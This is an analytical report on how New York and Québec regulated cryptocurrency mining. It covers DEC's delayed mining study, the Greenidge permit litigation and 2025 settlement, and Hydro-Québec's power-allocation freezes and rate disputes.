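DEC published the draft on 21 May 2025, eighteen months after the final version was due and six months after the permit rules had expired. According to a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, DEC found 11 mining operations with enough public information to study, and estimated that together they caused greenhouse gas emissions of about three million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. That is roughly ten times what Digihost told DEC it planned to emit at North Tonawanda.

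The total rests on the assumptions that all 11 sites used proof of work and ran at full capacity, neither of which DEC could confirm. Both push the estimate up, though probably not by much, because Bitcoin mines run almost constantly and most large mines use proof of work. The total would also miss any mine with no public records, which would make it too low. Mellins counted more than a dozen existing mines in 2022.

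The electricity figures are harder to trace. *New York's Cryptocurrency Mining Moratorium Set a Template Others Are Watching*, an unsigned and undated web article, attributes to the draft a figure of 7.7 million megawatt-hours a year for the 11 operators, with 6.1 million from the grid and 1.6 million from on-site generators. The source is weak, but the on-site figure is about the right size, since Greenidge's 107 megawatts would produce 0.94 million megawatt-hours if run all year. If the split is correct, about four-fifths of the electricity that New York's mines used came from the grid, which the 2022 permit rules did not cover. The same article reports that miners' projects made up about 28% of all the large connection requests waiting at the state's grid operator in March 2024, during the moratorium.

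For future emissions, the draft relies on the state's plan to get 70% of its electricity from renewable sources by 2030, which would cut the emissions that DEC attributes to grid-powered mines. Arnold & Porter note that New York has acknowledged it may miss its projections, and the Public Service Commission had already reported in the summer of 2024 that the state was unlikely to reach 70% in time. The average share of renewable power is also a poor guide to the emissions one more mine would cause. The state's dams and wind farms would run whether or not the mine existed, so stations that burn fuel would meet most of its extra demand.

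The draft lists policy options without requiring any of them. The strongest is an outright ban on proof-of-work mining, by statute or through business licences. Others would require mines to use zero-emission electricity, or to cut their use when the grid is under strain. DEC also suggested encouraging mines to capture waste heat and requiring them to disclose their energy sources and emissions, data its own study lacked. It said the draft did not replace the review that each mine must go through.

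DEC then held the eight hearings. Nearly 50 people attended the first, a midday video session for the Finger Lakes in July 2025, and many of the 27 who spoke criticised Greenidge, according to *Finger Lakes residents push back on cryptomining at regional hearing* (2025). The comment period closed on 25 September 2025.

By early December 2026, three years after the statutory deadline, there was still no public report of a final version. Parts of the draft are also out of date, because New York's budget for the 2027 fiscal year amended the Climate Act, as The National Law Review's *New York’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Amends Climate Act and SEQRA* explains. The draft used the Act's target of a 40% cut in emissions by 2030 as a yardstick. The budget replaced that target with a 60% cut by 2040, required only as far as it is feasible and cost-effective. The state now compares greenhouse gases by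 their warming over 100 years instead of 20, which makes methane count for much less, and it no longer counts emissions from extracting and transporting imported fuel outside its borders. As a result, the official footprint of a mine that burns natural gas is smaller than under the old rules, even if the mine emits as much as before.

### Criticism of the study and the law

Earthjustice and 27 other environmental organisations sent DEC joint comments at the end of the comment period, and Reinvent Albany (2025), a New York open-government group, published their summary. The organisations agreed with the draft about mining's energy demand, pollution and lack of transparency, and asked DEC to finish the study as soon as possible. They mainly complained that DEC had left out the effect on other people's electricity bills. They pointed out that some miners pay a tenth of the household rate, and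 called the difference a subsidy from everybody else. They also wanted more on tax breaks and on how few lasting jobs the mines bring.

The point about bills is fair, but comparing rates is not the best evidence for it. Large industrial customers usually pay less than households because they cost less per unit to serve, and in towns with cheap municipal hydropower, miners have had to pay for their own extra power since 2018. Benetton and colleagues' estimate that mining raised wholesale prices across upstate New York is more relevant, because it concerns customers with no mine in their town or on their utility. A study meant to cover "social and economic costs" should have addressed that estimate or explained why it did not.

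The groups proposed a tax on miners, an end to subsidies, electricity rates that protect other customers, and mandatory reporting. In October 2025 Democratic lawmakers began a campaign for two bills, one to tax mining and another to stop companies from operating on expired air permits (Zhang 2025, *NY lawmakers launch effort to clamp down on crypto mining*). The second bill would close a gap in the 2022 act. Before the act passed, Earthjustice said that a halt on fossil-fuelled mines was only a first step and that the state should examine the whole industry (*Cryptocurrency Industry Fights Proposed NY Moratorium*).

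The industry's objections date mostly from 2022 and concern the moratorium more than the study. Perianne Boring, who led the Digital Chamber of Commerce, a trade association, told a local television station that governments normally study an industry before they limit it (WENY's *New York to Become First State in the Nation to Limit Cryptocurrency*). Blockworks quoted another complaint, that New York would be the only state with a moratorium while others were studying or courting the industry. The Bitcoin Policy Institute's *New York Cryptocurrency Mining from Moratorium to Task Force* urged Hochul to veto the bill and support a task force instead, arguing that a task force could study the environmental effects just as well with less short-term damage.

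Boring's objection has some merit, since New York restricted the industry for two years and had published no findings when the restriction ended. But a task force would not obviously have produced findings sooner. A version of Vanel's bill had already become law in December 2018, nobody set up the task force, and the law expired at the end of 2020. Vanel blamed the pandemic, which began more than a year after the law was signed.

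## Why did the Greenidge plant keep mining?

The 2022 moratorium never applied to the Greenidge plant at Dresden, on Seneca Lake, because its owner had applied to renew the plant's air permit in March 2021. DEC refused the renewal under the Climate Act in June 2022 and confirmed the refusal in May 2024. The plant kept running throughout because, under New York law, an expired permit stays in force until the state makes a final decision on a timely renewal application. A court annulled the refusal in November 2024, and DEC settled a year later.

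### A plant licensed for occasional use

The Dresden plant dates from the 1930s and used to burn coal. In 1990 it emitted 3.2 million tons of greenhouse gases, according to *Greenidge Generation LLC v New York State Dept. of Envtl. Conservation* (2024), the Yates County Supreme Court ruling that annulled DEC's refusal. The plant closed in March 2011, and its owners gave up the air permit the next year. Greenidge bought the site in October 2012, converted a boiler to natural gas and built a 4.6-mile pipeline to feed it.

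DEC gave the plant a new five-year Title V permit in September 2016. In DEC's *Decision of the Regional Director* (2024), the agency's staff explain that they had expected the plant to run only when demand was high and to sell its power to the grid. Greenidge had not told them that it meant to use much of the electricity itself, so they had concluded that the plant would not create any new demand for energy.

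Greenidge tried out mining in 2019, and the town of Torrey, which includes Dresden, authorised a full data centre at the plant in 2020. The company later gave DEC these figures:

| Period | Sold to the grid (MWh) | Used for mining (MWh) | Greenhouse gases (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 170,297 | 0 | 172,309 |
| 2018 | 203,918 | 0 | 195,731 |
| 2019 | 61,232 | 7,812 | 64,607 |
| 2020 | 215,588 | 132,215 | 374,814 |
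| January to June 2021 | 76,486 | 112,474 | 195,493 |

Greenidge labelled the electricity in megawatts, but the numbers only make sense as megawatt-hours. The emissions come to nearly a tonne per megawatt-hour generated. The company estimates that burning the gas on site accounts for only a little over half of that, so the totals probably include emissions from producing and transporting the gas.

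City & State reported that Basil Seggos, then DEC's commissioner, said emissions had almost tripled since the plant shifted to mining. This roughly matches the table, which shows that emissions in 2020 were 2.6 times the average of the previous three years. How much of the rise came from mining depends on the comparison year. Mining accounts for about four-fifths of the extra electricity generated in 2020 compared with 2018, but only two-fifths compared with 2019, when the plant hardly ran. In the first half of 2021, the mining machines used 55% of the plant's output.

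### DEC's refusal

Section 7(2) of the Climate Act requires every state agency to check its permits against the state's emissions limits. For 2030 the limit was 246 million tonnes, 40% below the 1990 level. The check has three steps:

1. Consistency: would the permit be inconsistent with the limits, or interfere with meeting them?
2. Justification: if so, why should the limits give way? The agency must provide a detailed statement.
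3. Mitigation: what alternatives or reductions will the agency require?

Greenidge told DEC that the plant and its gas supply could emit at most 952,968 tonnes a year, 70% less than the coal plant had emitted in 1990. It said this was 0.23% of the state's 2030 limit, but the correct figure is 0.39%, and 0.23% is the share of the state's 1990 total. Either way, it was a small share of the state's emissions, as any single plant's would be.

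DEC and Greenidge disagreed mostly about which baseline to use for the plant's emissions. DEC compared them with those in 2016, when the plant was idle, and in 2020, when the Climate Act took effect, and they had risen since both years. Greenidge answered that it had not altered the plant in order to mine and was not asking for a higher emissions limit. But the plant emitted far less than its permit allowed, so it could mine more under an unchanged permit.

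In March 2022 Greenidge offered two binding conditions, a 40% cut in permitted emissions by the end of 2025 and zero-carbon generation by 2035. DEC's staff still refused the renewal on 30 June 2022. They found no justification for exceeding the limits, because Greenidge had not shown that the grid needed the plant or that mining had any economic or social value to the state. They also found no serious plan for moving the mine off natural gas.

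Air permits expire every five years, and Sierra Club's *NYSDEC Blocks Greenidge Bitcoin Mine, Cryptocurrency Moratorium awaits Hochul’s signature* (2022) argued that the decision meant DEC could now close any polluting plant that had no plan to switch to clean energy. The article also noted that the decision had not closed Greenidge.

### Why the old permit did not expire

The plant stayed open under a rule in New York's State Administrative Procedure Act. If a licence holder applies in time to renew a licence, the old one remains valid until the agency makes a final decision. If the agency refuses, the old licence lasts until the deadline for challenging the refusal in court, or a later date that a court sets.

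The rule protects businesses from slow agencies. Without it, DEC could have shut the plant in September 2021 by not answering. But it also lets a company that is losing its case keep operating for as long as the case lasts. The 2016 permit had a five-year term and was still in force more than four years after that term ended.

| Date | Event | Why the plant could keep running |
|---|---|---|
| 5 March 2021 | Greenidge applies for renewal | The permit has six months left |
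| 6 September 2021 | The permit's five-year term ends | DEC has not decided the application |
| 30 June 2022 | DEC's staff refuse the renewal | Greenidge asks for a hearing, so the refusal is not final |
| 22 September 2023 | A DEC judge orders a hearing on three issues | DEC still has no final decision |
| 8 May 2024 | DEC issues a final refusal | Greenidge still has time to sue, and does so on 15 August |
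| 20 August 2024 | A court temporarily stops DEC from closing the plant | The two sides agree to leave it open until the court rules |
| 14 November 2024 | The court annuls the refusal | The application is pending at DEC again |
| 7 November 2025 | DEC and Greenidge settle | DEC agrees to issue a new permit |

When the court annulled the refusal, it rejected the company's request for an emergency injunction as moot, because the Administrative Procedure Act would now keep the plant open without one.

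### The hearing that DEC cancelled

Greenidge's appeal went first to Elizabeth Phillips, an administrative law judge who hears disputes inside DEC. In September 2023 she ruled for DEC on the main points. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Greenidge Generation LLC v. New York State Department of Environmental Conservation*, a record of the case's filings, Phillips held that the Climate Act allowed DEC to refuse a renewal, and that its staff had not been wrong to find this one inconsistent with the state's limits.

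She nevertheless wanted a hearing on whether the plant's operation was justified, whether mitigation could remove the problem, and whether the permit would place an unfair burden on disadvantaged communities. DEC's staff had faulted Greenidge for offering no justification, but they had never specifically asked for one. The Climate Act was new, and DEC published draft guidance only after Greenidge had applied. In March 2021 a DEC engineer had told the company that the policy was at an early stage and changed often.

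Phillips also ruled that DEC could consider what the electricity was for when deciding whether the plant's emissions were justified, but not when deciding whether they were consistent with the emissions limits, since a tonne of carbon dioxide counts the same whatever the power is used for. At a hearing, DEC could therefore have argued that Bitcoin mining was a poor reason to exceed the limits.

The hearing never took place. In May 2024 Dereth Glance, the official to whom DEC had delegated the final decision, ruled that no issues remained for a hearing. She reasoned that an agency needs a statement of justification only if it wants to grant a permit despite the inconsistency. DEC's staff did not want to grant this one, so the inconsistency was enough to deny it.

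### What the court found wrong

Greenidge sued in New York's Supreme Court, a trial court. On 14 November 2024, Justice Vincent Dinolfo rejected the company's broadest claim, that the Climate Act only requires agencies to consider emissions and does not let them refuse applications. He followed a 2022 decision about the Danskammer power plant, and added that DEC's older rules already let it refuse an application that fails any standard set by law.

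Dinolfo also upheld the finding of inconsistency. He thought a reasonable official could have found the renewal consistent on Greenidge's facts, but that DEC's opposite conclusion was reasonable too. When both conclusions are reasonable, a New York court must accept the agency's.

Dinolfo ruled against DEC on justification. He found nothing in the act, the state's climate plan or DEC's own policies to explain how it decided whether it was "inclined" to grant a permit. Under DEC's reading, officials could weigh reasons for keeping one plant open and ignore the same reasons at another, without explaining the difference. He held that if inconsistency is DEC's only ground for refusal, it must also consider justification. He also objected to the cancelled hearing, because DEC's rules let an applicant contest any ground on which the staff refused a permit, and a lack of justification was one of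 the grounds they had given in 2022.

The text gives some support to DEC's reading. A statement explaining why the limits "may not be met" seems meant for an agency approving a project, since refusing one would not cause the limits to be exceeded. But DEC's own 2022 policy instructed staff to check whether a justification was available. That check has to come before a refusal, and Glance had cancelled the proceeding in which it would have happened.

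A hearing might have changed the result. After DEC's staff dismissed grid reliability as a reason to keep the plant, the grid operator called on it for extra power during the winter storms of December 2022. In March 2023 the operator refused to let Greenidge shut down for maintenance because supplies would have been too tight.

Dinolfo sent the application back to DEC. He rejected, for lack of evidence, the claim that DEC had secretly decided mining was undesirable. He would not consider whether federal electricity rules overrode the Climate Act, because Greenidge had not properly raised that argument at DEC first.

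Earthjustice's *New York Supreme Court Upholds DEC’s Authority to Enforce Climate Law* called the ruling a precedent-setting win, while Offenhartz (2024), in *New York judge rejects state efforts to shutter bitcoin mine*, reported for the Associated Press that the plant could stay open. Earthjustice was right about the law, but the ruling gave Greenidge more time, which was what it most needed.

### The 2025 settlement

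Greenidge appealed the parts of the ruling that upheld DEC's authority, and proceedings at DEC resumed. The two sides settled on 7 November 2025. Greenidge Generation's *Greenidge, New York State Agree on Historic New Air Permit* lists the main terms as a five-year permit and, by 2030, cuts of 44% in permitted emissions and 25% in actual emissions. DEC agreed that these limits made the plant consistent with the Climate Act.

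That last term resolved the problem Dinolfo had identified. A plant that is consistent with the limits needs no justification, so DEC never had to decide whether Bitcoin mining or the grid's need for the plant justified exceeding them.

Permitted emissions are the maximum the permit allows, and actual emissions are what the plant puts into the air. The old maximum was 641,878 short tons a year. A short ton is 907 kilograms, and the court's figure is about 9% lower, almost certainly because it is in metric tonnes. A 44% cut leaves about 359,000 short tons. Earthjustice says the plant emitted 388,000 short tons of carbon dioxide in 2023, so the new maximum is about 7% below that year's emissions. The cut in actual emissions could require a larger reduction. Measured from 2023, it would leave 291,000 short tons, but Greenidge did not say which year it would count from.

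The 40% cut that Greenidge offered in 2022 would have let the plant emit 385,000 short tons, almost exactly what it emitted in 2023. The settlement requires a slightly larger cut, but its deadline is five years later, and Greenidge's summary does not mention the zero-carbon promise for 2035. DEC's main gain is the limit on actual emissions.

The deal required a public comment period before DEC issued the final permit. But DEC had already promised to issue it, and the two sides had agreed that objections from the environmental groups in the case would not affect the terms.

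Greenidge's president, Dale Irwin, called the permit "tough, fair". Roman Cefali of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers, the union that had helped to block Kelles's bill in 2021, said that the deal was about jobs and praised Governor Hochul for resisting a "campaign of misinformation". The founders of Seneca Lake Guardian, a local group that had joined the case, called the deal a "disgusting betrayal" and accused Hochul of abandoning the Finger Lakes, according to *New York reverses course, grants Greenidge new air permit amid fierce backlash*. French and Zhang (2025) report in *Hochul administration approves permit deal for gas-powered cryptocurrency miner* that she approved a new gas pipeline on the same day.

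The settlement also ended the appeal, which the court formally dismissed in February 2026, so no appeals court ruled on Greenidge's claim that DEC had no power to refuse. Dinolfo's view remains the decision of one trial judge, supported by the Danskammer ruling.

### From Greenidge to Vulcan

By the time the company had secured its permit deal, mining was losing money. Mantius (2026) reports in *Dresden power plant could shift from Bitcoin mining to AI data centers* that mining a bitcoin cost the company 171.5% of the coin's value in the first half of 2026, up from 71.4% a year earlier. Across the whole company, including a site in North Dakota, Greenidge Generation (2026) reported mining 28 bitcoins in the first three months of 2026, down from 112 in the same months of 2025. Mining and hosting other people's machines together brought in $2.2 million, while selling electricity and being available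 to generate it brought in $18.7 million.

Poor returns thus seem to have reduced Greenidge's mining more than DEC's refusals did. Poor returns may not have reduced the plant's emissions, though, because it can burn gas to supply the grid as easily as to run its own mining machines, and its income from electricity had more than doubled in a year.

In July 2026 Greenidge changed its name to Vulcan Infrastructure and Power and announced that it would build data centres for AI. Its majority owner, the private equity firm Atlas Holdings, and several new partners together invested $39.3 million in September, and the company used its cash to repay a loan it could not otherwise have repaid. It said in July that it had "transitioned away" from Bitcoin mining, but Vulcan Infrastructure and Power (2026) described its mining in the third quarter as reduced.

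Vulcan's plans for Dresden depend on the grid, from which it has asked to draw 260 megawatts in total, almost two and a half times what its own plant can generate. Mantius reports that 60 megawatts have been approved. In May the local utility had proposed a contract to supply that amount without cuts at peak times. WXXI News reports that the other request is for 200 megawatts, enough for roughly 150,000 homes. That much demand would turn the site from a net seller of electricity into a net buyer, and Mantius warns that other customers' rates could rise.

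The air permit would give DEC little control over a data centre that buys its power from the grid. In July 2026 Hochul paused state permits for data centres of 50 megawatts or more, but DEC would not tell WXXI News whether the pause covered Vulcan. DEC said only that it had received no application for the change of use. Vulcan said the power plant would operate as before and keep to the emissions agreement.

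The firmest plan so far is much smaller. *What an AI project at Dresden could mean for Seneca Lake* (2026), a local news report, describes a 14-megawatt AI facility, well below the 50-megawatt threshold. Its prefabricated units would replace existing equipment. The company has no binding construction commitments and still needs customers, financing and approvals.

More than 200 people signed up for an online meeting about the plans that the Seneca Lake Pure Waters Association held in November. Its president, Bill Roege, explained that liquid can circulate around the computers in a closed loop, as in a car engine, but the heat still has to be released somewhere. Using lake water once and returning it warms the lake, evaporative cooling consumes water, and dry cooling needs more space and noisy fans. He was also concerned about the power plant itself, which already draws water for cooling and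 discharges it warm.

### North Tonawanda

The gas plant in North Tonawanda kept mining for a different reason. Fortistar needed the Public Service Commission's approval to sell the plant to Digihost, and environmental groups sued the Commission for granting it, but the mine started up while they were in court. In 2024 an appeals court remarked in that case that an agency must provide a justification if it finds an inconsistency. Dinolfo cited the remark in support of his own reading, but noted that it was probably not binding.

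Greenidge's opponents will have another chance at Dresden because an air permit comes up for renewal every five years, whereas a sale needs approval only once. North Tonawanda's own moratorium came more than a year after the mine there had started and did not close it. The town of Torrey authorised Greenidge's data centre in 2020. By November 2026, residents and environmental groups there were asking for restrictions on new and expanding data centres.

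## How did Québec stop allocating power to new miners?

Québec has halted new mines twice, each time by stopping its state-owned utility, Hydro-Québec, from allocating power to them. In June 2018 the government suspended miners' requests for power, and the Régie de l'énergie, the energy regulator, then replaced the industry's ordinary right to a connection with a dedicated block of 300 megawatts. Hydro-Québec had awarded only about a tenth of the block when the Régie froze the rest in January 2023. Eight months later the Régie eliminated the unawarded portion. Because almost all of Québec's electricity comes from dams, the dispute was more about who should get the power than about emissions.

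### The rush of 2018

Hydro-Québec had electricity to spare in 2017. Mining companies later told a court that the utility and the government had tried to attract them in 2017 and 2018 with competitive rates and talk of surpluses, according to Droit-inc's *Jusqu'où Québec peut-il guider la Régie de l'énergie?* (2026). Hydro-Québec then received requests for several thousand megawatts almost at once, and told the Régie that it lacked both the supply and the power line capacity to meet them all.

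Hydro-Québec's *Blockchain industry in Québec* describes the response, which had three parts:

1. A ministerial order temporarily stopped Hydro-Québec from processing miners' requests.
2. The cabinet issued an order in council, a formal decision of the government, telling the Régie to settle the terms on which miners could buy power. It asked the Régie to consider a separate customer category with its own rate, a reserved block of energy, more revenue for Hydro-Québec, jobs in Québec, and the winter peak.
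3. Hydro-Québec applied to the Régie on 14 June 2018 with a proposed method for choosing among projects.

The ministerial order was a stopgap. Between June and August the Régie reinforced the halt with a series of interim decisions. It provisionally created a class of customers who use electricity for "cryptographic use applied to blockchains", suspended their requests, and set a deterrent rate for any mining it had not authorised.

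The deterrent rate discouraged mining that a freeze on new connections would not prevent. The owner of a half-empty factory with a contract for 20 megawatts could fill the building with mining machines without asking for a new connection. Under the deterrent rate, the owner could still do this but would pay far more for the electricity.

Miners who were already running kept their power. The rate rules still treat a mine's highest recorded demand between January and 7 June 2018 as authorised, along with any power that Hydro-Québec had confirmed in writing before that date. Miners with confirmed power had until 3 March 2022 to request a connection, after which any unclaimed power fell under the deterrent rate.

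### The 300-megawatt block

The Régie heard twelve days of evidence and argument before issuing decision D-2019-052 on 29 April 2019. It made the customer class permanent and authorised a block of 300 megawatts, give or take 10%, as non-firm service. A miner in the block must cut its demand by 95% whenever Hydro-Québec asks, for up to 300 hours a year. Under the current rate, the utility gives two hours' notice and charges C$1 for each kilowatt-hour used above the limit, more than 20 times a large mine's normal energy price.

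Those 300 hours were meant to match Québec's winter peak, when heating drives demand to its highest. The Régie reasoned that with this condition Hydro-Québec would not have to buy extra capacity for the miners, or energy in the most expensive hours. Hydro-Québec welcomed the decision in *The Régie de l'énergie hands down its decision in the blockchain file* (2019) and said it could supply the new customers without harming its capacity balance.

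Hydro-Québec had wanted to sell the block by auction, with bids starting at least one cent per kilowatt-hour above the ordinary rate. The Régie rejected the auction and the minimum premium, and let authorised miners pay the same energy price as other businesses of their size. A full block would use about 2.5 million megawatt-hours a year, so each extra cent per kilowatt-hour would have brought in about C$25 million annually.

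Without an auction, the Régie needed another way to choose. It had Hydro-Québec mark each project out of 100:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Direct jobs in Québec per megawatt | 30 |
| Payroll of those jobs per megawatt | 30 |
| Investment in Québec per megawatt | 30 |
| Heat recovery, as a share of the electricity used | 10 |

The Régie set a minimum of 7.5% for heat recovery, so a mine drawing 10 megawatts would have to replace 0.75 megawatts of electric heating elsewhere, such as in a neighbouring building. The other scores were per megawatt, which let small mines compete with large ones, and the Régie also reserved at least 50 megawatts for projects of 5 megawatts or less. Sixty of the 100 points depended on jobs and wages, and mining provides little of either, as Plattsburgh had found.

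Energy used for mining outside these limits would cost 15 cents a kilowatt-hour. (All prices in this section are in Canadian dollars.) This rate would apply to new mines without an allocation, existing customers who switched to mining, and authorised miners who used more than their share.

Hydro-Québec had already agreed to supply 158 megawatts to existing miners, and the municipal utilities that buy power from it had agreed to supply 210. The new block brought the total to 668 megawatts. In a summary, the Régie de l'énergie explained that it thought a limit was prudent, given the scale of demand and the purchases needed to meet it. At that stage, it expected any later revision to raise the limit.

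### How much of the block miners received

Hydro-Québec invited proposals in 2019 and awarded 32.6 megawatts. In 2020 it selected a project at Matane by Flumen, a Québec company, but it put the project on hold at the end of 2023. The Régie ordered the utility to sign a connection agreement in 2024, and Hydro-Québec contested the order. It signed more than five years after selecting the project, and dropped its challenge a few months later, in February 2026.

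For the remaining 267 megawatts or so, the Régie dropped the points system and, in November 2021, approved a single first-come, first-served application window. Hydro-Québec had told the Régie that the energy balance would be very tight from 2025, but that it could supply the whole block without bringing forward new long-term contracts. The Régie planned to review the block's size when it set rates for April 2025.

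The window never opened. A year later Hydro-Québec asked the Régie to suspend it.

| Megawatts authorised for mining | Plan in April 2019 | After September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Hydro-Québec's existing miners | 158 | 158 |
| Dedicated block | 300 | 32.6 |
| Municipal utilities | 210 | 250.7 |
| Total | 668 | 441.3 |

The municipal utilities' share grew by about 41 megawatts over the period. They also get easier terms at the winter peak. Hydro-Québec can ask a municipal utility for 100 hours of reductions each winter instead of 300, and the utility may make the cut anywhere on its system and leave its miners running.

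### The freeze of January 2023

On 1 November 2022 Hydro-Québec filed its ten-year supply plan and asked for an urgent order suspending the window. The next day the cabinet issued a new order in council, 1697-2022. It told the Régie that reserving a block of power for one sector whose projects were neither priorities nor strategic threatened Hydro-Québec's ability to connect projects that were. The government also wanted the Régie to use "every means" to keep energy for strategic industries and for the shift away from fossil fuels.

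The utility based its case on its winter purchases. Even without new miners, it expected to buy nearly 3 million megawatt-hours on short-term markets each winter from 2025. By a rough calculation, the remaining 267 megawatts of the block, running for all but 300 hours from December to March, would have added about 0.7 million megawatt-hours, or nearly a quarter more.

The Régie de l'énergie's *Décision relative à la demande d'ordonnance de sauvegarde* (2023), numbered D-2023-002, followed on 10 January. Three mining companies, Bitfarms, Hive and Pow.Re, had opposed the request at a hearing by video, where each participant had 15 minutes to argue. They made these points:

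- Hydro-Québec was really asking the Régie to revise its 2021 decision, and the time for doing so had long passed.
- Until 1 November the utility had been telling customers that the window was about to open.
- Hydro-Québec had failed to carry out the Régie's order and should not benefit from its own default. Hive invoked the "clean hands" doctrine, under which a court may refuse help to a party that has itself behaved improperly.
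- An interim order should preserve the existing state of affairs, and Pow.Re argued that this one would not, because the Régie had already ordered the window to open.

The Régie applied the three tests that Québec courts use for a temporary injunction, though it said it was not bound by them. Hydro-Québec had to show a serious question with a reasonable prospect of success, harm that a later decision could not repair, and a balance of inconvenience in its favour. The Régie found that the utility passed all three. Miners would probably claim the 270 megawatts soon after the window opened, and Hydro-Québec could not later disconnect customers it had agreed to supply, so a full review of the block would have had no practical effect. If the miners won the review after a temporary halt, they would have lost only a few months.

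This reasoning is sound, but it covers only the period from November 2022. By then, miners had waited a year for a window that the Régie had ordered. The Canadian Federation of Independent Business, which did not oppose the freeze, complained that Hydro-Québec should have asked for it in the spring. The Régie did not directly answer Hive's clean-hands argument. It responded to the charge of a disguised revision by saying that decisions about supply and service concern the future and have to change with the energy situation.

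### The decision on the merits

The full review covered the whole supply plan. Chapter 5 of the Régie de l'énergie's *Décision sur le fond* (2023), D-2023-109, issued on 20 September 2023, covers the block. The main disagreement was over whether to measure the miners' effect in megawatts or megawatt-hours.

Bitfarms argued that its machines were one of the best tools available for managing the winter peak because they would shut down then at no cost to the utility. For the rest of the year, the company said it would buy power that other customers did not need, and the income would help pay for the energy transition. Hydro-Québec answered that the mining companies kept forgetting the energy balance. The Régie accepted that the block would add little to peak demand but agreed with Hydro-Québec about the energy balance.

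This is because a mine that cuts 95% of its load for 300 hours a year gives up only about 3% of its yearly consumption. The unallocated part of the block would still have used around 2.3 million megawatt-hours a year. When the Régie approved the block, Hydro-Québec forecast a surplus of 6 or 7 million megawatt-hours for 2026. In the new plan, that surplus had almost disappeared, even without counting these miners.

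Bitfarms's argument about income depends on that surplus too. Miners help everyone else when they buy electricity that would otherwise go unused, but once the utility has to contract for new supply to serve them, it may spend more on each kilowatt-hour than they pay. Hydro-Québec has since proposed a rate for large data centres that it says reflects the value of its electricity. The rate averages 13 cents a kilowatt-hour, about double what large customers pay now.

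Hive's best point was that the Régie had known in 2021 that the balance would be very tight from 2025, and had approved the window anyway. The Régie agreed that the tightness was not new, but found that it had become worse. In 2021 the utility could have supplied the block without bringing forward new long-term contracts, but by 2023 it no longer could.

Hive also argued that the 2021 decision was final and that any request to revise it was due within 30 days. Bitfarms argued that the change would alter the rates and that the law allows this only in a rate case. Hydro-Québec replied that it was asking to change its conditions of service, which define the block, and that finality works differently for a regulator than in a lawsuit between two parties. The Régie agreed, as it had in January.

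The Cree First Nation of Waswanipi, in northern Québec, proposed a compromise that would have reserved 100 megawatts for mines that reused at least half their heat, created at least one job per megawatt and had majority funding from local authorities. One of its proposed projects needed about 8 megawatts and would have heated greenhouses. The Régie said it favoured reusing heat but turned the proposal down. A mine gives off heat at a constant rate, while a greenhouse needs heat only at certain times. With no surplus electricity, the Régie thought it better to supply only what the greenhouse needed. Growers had had their own cheaper electricity rate since 2020.

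The Régie set the unallocated part of the block at zero, but refused Hydro-Québec's request to close the remaining 32.6 megawatts to new customers. That power was already in the forecasts. If one of the selected miners gives up its project or cancels its contract, the next applicant can take its place. Hydro-Québec had objected that this would force it to maintain a waiting list and a web page.

Hydro-Québec argued in part that miners would put more pressure on any block of power still open in Québec because they had fewer places to go. British Columbia, New Brunswick and Manitoba had all recently suspended new mines.

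### Permission from a minister

While the case was under way, Québec passed a law that lowered the size at which Hydro-Québec's obligation to serve ends, so any customer wanting 5 megawatts or more, in any industry, needs the minister's authorisation. Demand went well beyond mining. According to a Radio-Canada headline filed as evidence in a later case, there were more than 150 requests for 30,000 megawatts, a hundred times the original mining block.

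The minister can assess projects individually and choose the most promising. Hydro-Québec told the Régie that reserving a block of power for miners would fit poorly with that discretion and would favour mining over strategic industries that had no block. It also worried that miners would split large projects into pieces under 5 megawatts to avoid the minister's review. Bitfarms called this risk theoretical, since evidence in the case put the total for all projects below 5 megawatts at 17 megawatts.

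A later rule closed that route by lowering the threshold for mining to 50 kilowatts, enough for about 14 modern machines, while keeping it at 5 megawatts for other uses. Mondaq's *Centres de données au Québec* dates both thresholds to 2023, but in September of that year the Régie still treated smaller mines as outside the minister's process.

During the 2023 case, Hydro-Québec confirmed that a new mine of 5 megawatts or more would pay the deterrent rate rather than the ordinary one, even with the minister's approval, because the block had no power left to allocate. Bitfarms objected that this contradicted the 2019 decision, which had reserved the deterrent rate for unapproved mining.

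### The 19.5-cent proposal

Existing miners had so far kept the ordinary rate. On 19 February 2026 Hydro-Québec asked the Régie to raise it to an average of 19.5 cents a kilowatt-hour. Hydro-Québec's *Modifications proposées au tarif pour usage cryptographique appliqué aux chaînes de blocs* (2026) sets the current and proposed prices side by side. A large mine pays a monthly charge for each kilowatt of its peak demand and an energy price for each kilowatt-hour:

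| Large mine | Current | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly charge per kilowatt | $16.57 | $49.06 |
| Energy, authorised use | 4.3 cents | 13.1 cents |
| Energy, unauthorised use | 18.8 cents | 50 cents |
| Average for an authorised mine running all month | 6.6 cents | 19.8 cents |

The last row spreads the monthly charge over 730 hours. The result is slightly above Hydro-Québec's average of 19.5 cents, perhaps because some large customers get a credit for taking power at high voltage. By either figure, the price triples. An authorised mine would pay about as much as an unauthorised one pays now, roughly 21 cents including the monthly charge.

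Existing customers would pay 57% of the new rate (about 11 cents) from November 2026, 78% (about 15 cents) from April 2027, and the full rate from April 2028.

A law in force since June 2025 lets the cabinet state economic, social and environmental "concerns" that the Régie must take into account in any decision. On 28 January 2026, the cabinet stated in order 88-2026 that miners should pay at least the rate for unauthorised use, which indexation had raised from 15 cents to around 18. A second order stated a similar concern about data centres. Hydro-Québec filed its application the day after the orders were published.

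In their court application, Hive and Bitfarms (2026) argued that the government aimed to drive mining out of Québec. By then, mining was no longer either company's main business. The Logic reports that Bitfarms had renamed itself Keel Infrastructure and was turning its sites into AI data centres. Flumen brought a separate case against both orders.

On 26 October 2026 Justice Élif Oral of the Superior Court annulled the orders. Québec's cabinet had used a power that covers only "concerns", whereas British Columbia's cabinet can give its utilities regulator binding directions about mining. The government's lawyers called the orders mere suggestions, but Oral pointed out that the law requires the Régie to take such concerns into account. If the Régie followed the order on mining, it would give up its exclusive power to set rates, and if it ignored the order, it would break the law. She held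 that a concern can influence a decision, but here the government had fixed the minimum before the rate case began.

Her reasoning does not affect the earlier halts. She noted that none of the other orders put before her, including earlier ones about mining, had set a rate or a way to calculate it. She also rejected the claim of bad faith. The province's electricity surpluses had disappeared, and she found nothing improper in limiting industries that use a lot of power and, in the government's view, bring modest benefits. Bitfarms had warned investors in 2021 that its electricity rates could change.

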